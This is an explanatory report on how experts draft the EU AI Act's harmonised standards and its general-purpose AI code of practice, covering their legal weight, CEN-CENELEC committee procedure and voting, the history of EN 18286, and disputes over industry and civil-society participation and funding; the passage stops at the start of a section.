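# Technical experts in the drafting of EU AI Act standards and the general-purpose AI code of practice

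## What are harmonised standards and codes of practice, and what legal weight do they have?

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start to apply in stages up to August 2028. Most of these duties fall on providers, the companies or bodies that develop an AI system or model and place it on the EU market. The Act sets out what providers must achieve but often not how, and it leaves much of that detail to harmonised standards and codes of practice. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that private standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that outside experts draft under the Commission's AI Office.

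Most of the people who write harmonised standards and codes of practice are not EU officials. How much their drafting matters depends on the finished document's legal effect, which is quite different for a standard and a code.

### What providers must do

The heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that EU law already requires an outside body to check.

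Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs. Article 13 requires the provider to give information to the organisations using the system, and Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 applies to the provider, which must run a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and monitoring after the sale.

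None of these articles sets a numerical threshold for accuracy or data. For example, the Act does not specify how accurate a CV filter has to be, or how many applicants from which groups its training data should include.

A separate set of duties applies to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, sets four duties for providers. They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for the authorities, and give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

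Systemic risk, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort. Article 55 places additional duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

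### The method since 1985

EU product laws set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission traced this method to the "New Approach" of 1985 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Regulation 1025/2012 on standardisation governs how the Commission requests standards and what it must check. The method was developed for product safety, but the AI Act also uses it to protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Much of the later argument about the standards stems from this wider use.

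EU law recognises three European standards organisations:

- CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, covers most products and services.
- CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation, covers electrical equipment.
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications and related technology.

The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint technical committee, JTC 21, drafts them. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, appoint experts to the committees and vote on the drafts. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and organised the code of practice for them.

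### Presumption of conformity

Article 40 of the AI Act gives harmonised standards their legal force, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). A system or model that conforms to all or part of a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements that the standard or part covers. Conforming to a standard on data quality, for example, creates no presumption of compliance with Article 14 on human oversight. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU, a step known as citation. According to a European Commission Q&A, each cited standard will carry an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements.

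The Commission wrote in its questions and answers that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it went further and wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". The first description is better, because an authority can rebut the presumption and, under Article 82, can demand action even against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If a provider follows the standard, the authority must show that this was not enough, rather than the provider having to show that its own reading of "sufficiently representative" is right.

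Even a good standard has no such effect before it is cited. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on management systems for organisations that work with AI, and decided that it could not satisfy Article 17. The standard and the Act define "risk" differently and give the management system different purposes, so the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a new standard. Once a harmonised standard is cited, the Court of Justice treats it as part of EU law.

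The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, which appeared that month. The others were still in development. A provider can therefore hope for a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for its system's data, accuracy or human oversight.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may choose its own technical solutions and explain in its documentation how they meet each requirement. But Article 43 lets the provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies faces at a distance, assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to do such checks. For AI in regulated products, some product laws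 similarly let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that a manufacturer may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Most providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their own systems whether or not they use harmonised standards.

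### Common specifications

Under Article 41, the Commission may write technical rules itself, called common specifications, but only after it has asked for a standard and the request has failed. It adopts them in an implementing act, which is a binding measure made under the control of the member states. A request fails if the standards organisations refuse it, miss the deadline, or produce a standard that does not fit the request or deals too weakly with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and no prospect of one within a reasonable time.

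The Commission steps in with common specifications only where the private standards bodies fail. A provider that follows these specifications enjoys the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. Article 41 requires a provider that does not follow them to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so it faces a stricter requirement than a provider that ignores a standard. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

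The deadlines for the AI Act standards have passed, so the Commission could adopt common specifications. But it told the Ombudsman, in answer to questions put in September 2025, that it was not planning to do so at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Codes of practice

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice for general-purpose models. There is one such code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the code" from here on). The European Commission's separate *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers the marking and labelling of synthetic text, images, audio and video.

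Articles 53(4) and 55(2) set out the code's legal weight in nearly identical terms. The first covers the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models, and the second covers the extra duties that come with systemic risk. Under both, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Providers who comply with a harmonised standard receive a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty. Providers who do not adhere to an approved code or do not comply with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (Article 55(2)).

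A provider may "rely on" a code, but only a standard brings the presumption of conformity. A company that signs the code has a recognised way to show how it complies, and the AI Office knows what to look for, but the Office does not have to presume that the company has complied. The drafters wrote this into the code. ETO AGORA's copy of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing can still help a provider that faces a fine, because Article 101 obliges the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

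Until July 2026 the Commission could in principle have approved a code by implementing act and given it "general validity within the Union", under the older wording of Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu preserves. The Omnibus removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit, and publishes the result. The legislators explained in recital 41 that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so formal approval was not strictly necessary.

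The repair left some problems. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although no procedure for approving one remains. Recital 41 suggests that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), a provision about representatives of non-EU companies, where it evidently means Article 55(2). Read literally, the "or" in the third sentence would also require even a signatory to prove alternative means of compliance, since no signatory can comply with a standard that does not exist. The only sensible reading is that the sentence applies to providers who use neither a code nor a standard.

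The word "until" matters more, because it makes the code formally a stopgap. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117* provides for its replacement once a standard has been published and assessed as suitable. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models, so only the code is available for now.

| | Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | The code for general-purpose models |
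|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Experts in a committee of CEN and CENELEC | Independent experts, in a process that the AI Office organises |
| Who approves | National standards bodies vote; the Commission then decides on citation | The Commission assesses adequacy after hearing the AI Board |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity, once cited | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
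| Voluntary? | Yes, but some providers need the standards to avoid an outside check | Yes |
| Without the standard or the code | The provider shows by its own means that it meets the requirements, or follows common specifications if there are any | The provider shows the Commission alternative adequate means of compliance |

The standard is the stronger instrument on paper in every row that concerns legal effect, but the code has had a head start because the duties it supports already apply.

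### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council postponed both dates in the Omnibus, partly because standards were lacking. They signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain AI practices |
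| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

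The Act treats products already on the market more leniently. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems already on the market when their compliance date arrives stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit of a type and model before that date can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

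## How does an expert's draft become a harmonised standard?

The Commission asks for a standard, and CEN and CENELEC develop it. Experts write the text in a working group, a committee of national delegations decides when it is ready, and the national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard. An individual expert can influence the wording at most of these steps but has no personal vote at any of them.

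### The standardisation request

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request, C(2023)3215, which standards catalogues list as M/593. It followed the Act's draft text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871 or M/613, repealed it and brought the details into line with the final law. The scope stayed the same. Both requests cover ten areas:

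1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping through automatic logs
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management, including monitoring after the sale
10. conformity assessment, meaning the procedures for checking a system against the rules

The Commission wants at least one harmonised standard for each of the first nine areas, but it also accepts another kind of document, such as a technical specification, for the tenth.

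The 2025 request was dated only ten weeks before its deadline of 31 August 2025. Enquiry, the stage at which the public can comment on a draft, alone takes twelve weeks, and the first of the requested drafts didn't reach that stage until October 2025. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace it if standards are still missing then.

An expert has little direct say at this point. The Commission drafts the request and consults the standards bodies, the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and the AI Board. Two policymakers told the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge that much of the bargaining over content takes place before the Commission issues the text (*European standardization in flux*, *Journal of Standardisation*, 2026). Hennessy and Mügge also read the choice of addressees as a deliberate demotion of ETSI, the third European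 standards organisation, which the Commission suspected of giving some multinationals too many votes. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request. Their Technical Boards, on which each national member has one delegate, decide by weighted vote. They accepted the 2023 request.

### The committee and its working groups

CEN and CENELEC had set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two years before the first request. The Danish national body, Danish Standards, runs its secretariat. By November 2025 the committee had 40 standards projects published or under way, by Hennessy and Mügge's count, and it meant 31 of them to become harmonised standards. Five working groups share the work:

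- Working Group 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, handles questions that cut across the standards, such as whether they fit together and who takes part.
- Working Group 2, on operational aspects, writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- Working Group 3 deals with engineering aspects.
- Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, writes a framework for trustworthy AI that touches nearly all the requested standards.
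- Working Group 5 deals with cybersecurity.

An expert normally joins a national mirror committee, the group inside a national standards body that follows JTC 21. The national body then appoints the expert to a working group. Organisations with observer status in JTC 21, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, may also appoint experts.

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), working group experts serve "in a personal capacity". They may argue for what they think is right, although the rules advise them to know their country's position so that the draft does not fail later. Delegates to the full committee must instead present a national view that takes account of all the interests affected. Each country sends one joint delegation, normally of no more than three people. Only the committee's members, which are the national bodies, can vote there.

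### Who holds the pen, and what counts as consensus

A working group usually assigns each draft to one expert, the project leader or editor, who writes the text and incorporates other people's proposals. This person has considerable influence over wording but little formal power. CEN-CENELEC's rules on working groups mention only a convenor, who is responsible for the proper conduct of the work, and optionally a secretary. The parent committee appoints the convenor for up to six years, with possible extensions. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page lists Christian Grafenauer, a German expert, as convenor for the quality management standard, EN 18286. An editing committee may polish the language afterwards but not reopen technical questions.

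Other experts in the group can propose text, comment on successive drafts and object. An objection stops the draft only if it prevents consensus. CEN's voting guidance, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The group must also have tried to take every view into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity is stricter, because a single negative vote defeats it.

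One determined expert cannot veto a draft. An objection carries weight if it concerns something substantial, the expert sustains it, and an important interest supports it. The definition of consensus does not specify which interests are important, so whoever judges consensus has a lot of discretion. In the working group, this is the convenor, who needs the group's agreement. In JTC 21, it is the chair, who has no vote and must set aside any national viewpoint. If the chair cannot obtain consensus, the national members can decide by majority, provided the committee records any sustained opposition.

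An expert whose proposal fails in the working group can therefore try again through a national delegation, and the committee can still reject what the working group accepted. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC departed from this order for six delayed drafts by giving the text to a small drafting group first.

### The Commission in the room

Seven officials from the Commission's digital department are registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. Five of them work in the AI Office unit for regulation and compliance. The seven officials attend plenary, working group and task group meetings. The Commission told the Ombudsman that they explain the law to the experts and point out early any problem that would later prevent citation. They have no vote and do not draft. The Commission added that it may not interfere in the technical content so long as the standard follows the proper procedure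 and matches the law.

That last condition allows a lot, because much of the dispute over an AI standard is about what the law requires. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and sent comments. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The AI Office unit that supplies most of the observers took part in the review, and the Commission relies on its expertise for the final assessment. An expert may be free to ignore an official's advice, but the unit it comes from will help decide whether the finished standard has any legal effect.

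Hennessy and Mügge investigated how far the Commission uses this position. They examined more than fifty primary documents, including legislation, policy papers and public statements, and reviewed ten years of annual reports from the standards organisations. Between October 2024 and March 2025 they also interviewed ten policymakers, standard setters and civil society representatives, and talked to others at conferences. They chose interviewees largely by who was willing to talk. Nobody would go on the record, so other researchers cannot check that part of the evidence.

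The Commission's digital department told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved in AI standardisation "much more than usual". The Commission also chose to assess the AI standards with its own staff, whereas for other laws it usually relies on outside reviewers, known as HAS consultants.

The evidence that officials intervene directly in drafting is weaker. Two JTC 21 participants told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when a working group's text departed from the Act, and a Corporate Europe Observatory report suggested the same. Hennessy and Mügge considered this too little to confirm direct intervention and listed it as "not observed" in their table of tactics. One Commission policymaker told them that knowledge of the substance, rather than political pressure, wins arguments in standard setting.

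They nevertheless conclude that the EU has recently moved towards a "public takeover or co-optation" of European standardisation. They rely heavily on the exceptional measures of October 2025, although they write only that these would be extraordinary interference *if* the Commission had pressed for them. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the Commission watches this committee unusually closely and uses its power over citation to give weight to its reading of the law.

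A better-documented example from the history of EN 18286 is the Commission's rejection of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, in the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith, the AI Office expressed its doubts in May 2024, and the standards bodies approved the project for a new European standard in October. JTC 21 participants had also objected to the international text, but the Commission's rejection ruled out the easier route of adopting an existing standard.

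### Enquiry

Once JTC 21 agrees that a draft is ready, CEN or CENELEC sends it to the national bodies for Enquiry, which combines a public consultation with a first vote. Enquiry lasts twelve weeks, or sixteen if a national body asks for an extension before it starts. Anyone may comment through a national body, and organisations with observer status may also comment. An expert who failed to persuade the working group can raise the point again in writing at this stage.

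JTC 21 then has to decide what to do with each comment, though it does not have to accept the changes proposed. It can leave the detailed work to the working group, where the editor and other experts go through the comments and revise the text, but the committee stays responsible and must formally approve the outcome. If there is a meeting to resolve comments, the committee should make it as easy as possible for the people who sent them to take part.

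The national bodies vote at the same time. A body can approve, disapprove or abstain, and it must justify a negative vote. CEN expects the vote to reflect the balance of opinion among the country's industry, public authorities and civil society. The mirror committee normally has to work out that balance. If the national interests cannot agree, or nobody in the country has the expertise, the body should abstain. Experts can argue their case in the mirror committee, but the national body casts the vote.

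Under CEN's guidance, a national body that approves a draft at Enquiry is expected to approve it again at the Formal Vote. It may change its vote if the text has changed substantially or if the HAS consultant has given a negative assessment, but not merely because the committee rejected its comments. A body that voted no at Enquiry may vote no again for that reason. An expert who considers a change essential should therefore persuade the mirror committee to disapprove the draft at Enquiry rather than approve it with a comment.

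If the Enquiry shows no consensus, JTC 21 can revise the draft and hold a second Enquiry. If that also shows no consensus, JTC 21 cannot hold a third, and the standards bodies must drop the project or consider publishing the draft as another type of document.

### How the national votes count

Each JTC 21 project follows the voting rules of the organisation that leads it, either CEN or CENELEC. EN 18286 went through CEN, where a draft needs support from at least 55% of the members voting. The countries in favour must also hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

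CEN has 34 national members, and some of them, including those of the United Kingdom and Türkiye, come from countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which joins the EU with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN therefore counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the EEA. A 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation led to this rule, which CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied to decisions launched from 10 July 2023. The possible outcomes, as set out in CEN's *Voting policy* and the internal regulations, are as follows:

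| All 34 members | The 29 EEA members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | CEN adopts the standard, and every member must implement it |
| Against | In favour | CEN adopts the standard, which binds the EEA members and any others that voted for it |
| In favour | Against | The Technical Board looks for consensus; failing that, the EEA members decide by weighted vote |
| Against | Against | The draft fails |

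The British and Turkish bodies represent almost a quarter of the population in the full count, but they cannot block a standard that the EEA members want. Large countries matter most among the EEA members. Germany and France together have about a third of the EEA population, according to the figures in CEN-CENELEC's rules. If every EEA member votes, those two fall just short of blocking a standard and need one more country the size of Austria. Small countries can also block a draft, whatever their populations, if 14 of the 29 EEA members vote against it.

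An expert's nationality therefore matters more than it might seem to in the working group. Two experts may have equal standing in the discussion, but an objection that wins over the German mirror committee carries much more weight in the vote than one that wins over the Maltese committee.

### The Formal Vote, and whether EN 18286 had one

After the Enquiry, JTC 21 prepares a final text, and the national bodies vote on it for eight weeks. They cannot attach conditions to their votes. CEN keeps any technical comments for the next revision, so an expert who spots a mistake at this stage usually has to wait until then for a correction. The Technical Board can approve limited technical changes after a positive vote, but only in exceptional cases and to prevent a defective standard.

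JTC 21 may skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no changes to the technical content. The official announcements of EN 18286's approval and publication do not mention a Formal Vote, so whether JTC 21 skipped it has to be inferred from other evidence.

The best evidence is the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which puts the standard at stage 5060, "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", on 11 June 2026. The Enquiry had ended in January, so this must be a later vote. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also places the approval in June.

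The text had also changed in the meantime. The scope in the Enquiry draft covered the definition, implementation, maintenance and "improvement" of a quality management system. The 2026 catalogue description omits "improvement" and adds a sentence explaining that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems. Under the ordinary rules, the committee had to hold a Formal Vote if it treated any of its changes as technical. EN 18286 almost certainly went through one, though none of these pages gives the result by country.

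| Date | Step for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The standards bodies approve the project |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The Formal Vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 23 July 2026 | The British national body announces its edition |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce publication |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation takes effect |

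If the Formal Vote lasted the prescribed eight weeks, it opened in mid-April, which gave JTC 21 about twelve weeks to deal with the Enquiry comments and finish the text. The standard took 21 months from project approval to adoption. It was adopted well after the Commission's deadline, but in less than the three to five years that CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) gave as the usual time for a European standard.

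Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July as the adoption date. This is probably the date of ratification, when the Technical Board notes the result of the vote. National bodies must then publish the standard unchanged, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Estonian body, EVS, announced its edition in August in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026).

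BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), its announcement of 23 July, stated that the standard provided a presumption of conformity. The standard did not yet do so, because the Commission had not cited it.

### Assessment, citation and later objections

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that it finds inadequate, even if every country voted for it. Before citing a standard, it checks whether the text meets the request and covers the legal requirements it claims to cover, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The AI Office does this assessment itself and can call on the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Neither the experts who wrote the standard nor the national bodies that voted for it have a formal part in the decision.

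The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, about three months after adoption. The Commission used to list references to harmonised standards among the notices in the Official Journal, but moved them to the part reserved for legislation after the Court of Justice's 2016 *James Elliott* judgment on the standards' legal status.

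A member state or the European Parliament can still challenge a citation under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 by objecting that the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An individual expert cannot start this procedure and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The other way to reopen the text is the standards bodies' own periodic review, which must take place at least every five years, though JTC 21 can begin one earlier.

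## Who gets a seat on the standards committee, and what does it cost?

Anyone can ask a national standards body for a place in JTC 21's work, so the committee's membership depends mostly on who has a reason to apply and who can afford to keep attending. Two counts from early 2025 differ on who the members are. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a committee made up mostly of companies and consultancies. According to the European Commission, the committee's own questionnaire showed that more than half of the experts were from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

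### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. It added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and a few from sources such as conference pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 were from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 from other categories. Companies and consultancies together accounted for 55% of the total.

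These figures are better evidence of dominance by companies in general than by the large technology firms the report mainly criticises. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US firms. Civil society had about as many representatives in total. The claim that Big Tech dominates rests more on the group's interviews with over ten participants.

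The questionnaire came from JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs. According to ETUC (2025), the task group surveyed committee members and experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented, and planned to compare the answers with attendance at plenary meetings. The survey ran from 14 to 31 March 2025. The results circulated inside the committee in August, and in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ETUC promised a synthesis in the next issue. That issue contained none, and the one after it listed the survey's topics without figures. The Commission published one sentence on the result, with no percentages, number of respondents or response rate.

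How consultants are classified could explain much of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory counted all 24 with industry and pointed out that they need not disclose their clients. In the questionnaire, a consultant might have answered "independent". If the 29 others in the sample came from public authorities and similar bodies, counting as few as seven of the 24 consultants as independents would end the majority held by companies and consultancies. Small firms are also hard to classify. In its December 2025 issue, ETUC listed Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, under civil society.

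Each method could also have reached an unrepresentative group. Experts who care about diversity had more reason than others to answer a questionnaire about it. Consultants and company staff have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the Observatory's list missed at least 57. If all the missing experts came from outside industry, which is unlikely, the share from companies and consultancies would fall to 39% or less.

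In that response, dated 8 January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited the questionnaire as evidence that industry was not in the majority. New funding for other experts cannot explain the change. The EUACT-AI project offered to fund experts working in JTC 21, but its call for applications closed only four days before the questionnaire did, as ETUC reported in April 2025.

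A few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, which provides a check that doesn't rely on LinkedIn or a questionnaire. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half of the places on the French committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. The British committee had 89 members, over half from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. These are only three countries, and some civil society groups reach JTC 21 without a mirror committee. Still, given these lists, industry is very unlikely to be a small minority of the experts. Companies and consultancies probably hold about half of the seats in JTC 21, and civil society perhaps a tenth. The questionnaire's result is compatible with this, because it groups civil society with academics, public authorities and independents.

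Neither count shows who drafts the standards. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the standards and at most five write them. A company that pays someone to draft full-time can have far more influence on the text than its share of the seats suggests.

### The ways in, and which of them carry a vote

An expert from outside industry can enter JTC 21 by several routes, but only the national mirror committee leads to a vote.

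| Way in | Who uses it | Influence on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| National mirror committee | Companies, academics, public authorities and non-profits that join a national standards body | Helps to form the position on which the national body votes |
| Annex III organisation | ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS | No vote, but may publish an opinion alongside the ballot |
| Liaison | Other organisations that JTC 21 admits, such as 5Rights | No vote |
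| Separate agreement | The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, from January 2026 | No vote |

Joining a mirror committee usually means paying a membership fee to the national body, according to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC. The fee matters little to a multinational, which can join in every country where it has a branch. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that in Google's place he would send his best people to Germany and France and then "echo everywhere". Another participant described a meeting where experts from seven countries, who turned out to have the same line manager, all supported the same view.

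Microsoft's standards officers regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They must present the agreed national view, but delegation leaders usually have time to prepare, their opinions are usually respected at home, and they can choose how strongly to argue a point. Microsoft also provided the venue for JTC 21's plenary in Dublin in February 2024. In response to criticism of this, the Commission pointed out that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary.

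Consumer groups and unions have to win support country by country, and many countries give them little help. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that responded had no office or contact person for small firms, societal groups or academics who wanted to take part in national standardisation, while four had one for all these groups.

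ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, tried to fill part of this gap in 2025. ETUC reported that June that ANEC had used money from the European AI & Society Fund to train nine consumer professionals from eight countries to work in their national mirror committees. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, also takes part through national bodies. Its representatives attended the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as members of national delegations, which can vote.

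The Annex III organisations get their name from an annex to the EU's standardisation regulation, which guarantees a place for small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. These organisations don't need an invitation from a national body. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation for committee officers, they can join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, see the working documents, and comment at Enquiry and during the Formal Vote.

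Annex III organisations can also submit a favourable or unfavourable opinion on the draft at either vote, a right that other experts lack. National bodies can see the opinion while the ballot is open, but it does not affect the result. In its part of the same presentation, ETUC called this right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and said that it rarely used it. It added that it did not have 34 experts, one for each member of CEN and CENELEC, to argue its case in the national bodies that vote.

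Liaison status gives an outside organisation a formal link to the committee, and it is not limited to public-interest groups. JTC 21 has granted it to the children's rights group 5Rights and to AIRISE, a group of 14 organisations that promotes AI in manufacturing. The Commission says that Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also participate actively.

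The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights joined the standards work late, through an agreement in January 2026. Before that, it contributed from outside, for example at an ANEC webinar in April 2025 on translating privacy and non-discrimination into technical standards. The agreement gives experts on rights a more regular route into the work, but it cannot give the agency a vote. By the time it was made, CEN had closed, or was about to close, the Enquiry on the quality management standard.

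### Grants and posts

The EU pays the Annex III organisations to take part in standardisation. The figures below are the Commission's yearly averages for *all* their standards work, of which AI is a small part:

- **SBS**, Small Business Standards, received €1.65 million. It holds the convenorship of Working Group 2.
- **ANEC** received €1.37 million. It has experts in all the working groups and co-chairs the Inclusiveness task group.
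- **ECOS**, the Environmental Coalition on Standards, received €833,000. It seems to follow the AI standards without joining much in the technical discussions.
- **ETUC** received €366,000. It chairs the Inclusiveness task group and works in several of the working groups.

The total is about €4.2 million a year. ETUC's share has to support work on subjects as different as hairdressers' gloves, emergency stop buttons and wind turbines. Its secretariat has 3.6 full-time posts for standardisation, and 14 to 17 experts represent it on technical committees across all subjects.

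The Commission's June 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that EU funding mostly offset the organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the funding often insufficient. Both can be right, because the evaluation covers what the organisations spent on the committees they joined and leaves out the committees they could not afford to join. Before joining a committee, ETUC asks whether the standard directly affects workers, whether it has a suitable expert, and whether it can pay for several years of work.

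The posts partly offset the lack of votes. As convenor of Working Group 2, SBS supplies the person who judges consensus on the risk management and quality management standards. But SBS represents businesses, and its interests differ from those of a job applicant rejected by a CV filter. Small firms want standards they can afford to apply, which may or may not mean stronger protection.

ETUC and SBS also persuaded JTC 21 to set up the Inclusiveness task group in January 2023. The group meets monthly, and its members include civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission. It publishes the newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers, and has tried to involve people who cannot join the committee. In April 2025, for example, it held an online workshop with the AI Standards Hub where the editors of the risk management standard presented its structure to invited civil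 society groups. After the questionnaire, the task group proposed measures to widen participation, but these are on the same internal platform as the questionnaire results.

Individual experts who need support can apply for funding from the StandICT.eu initiative, and the EUACT-AI call covered attending meetings, drafting and reporting. Experts without this funding typically pay for their own travel and hotels.

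### What the work takes

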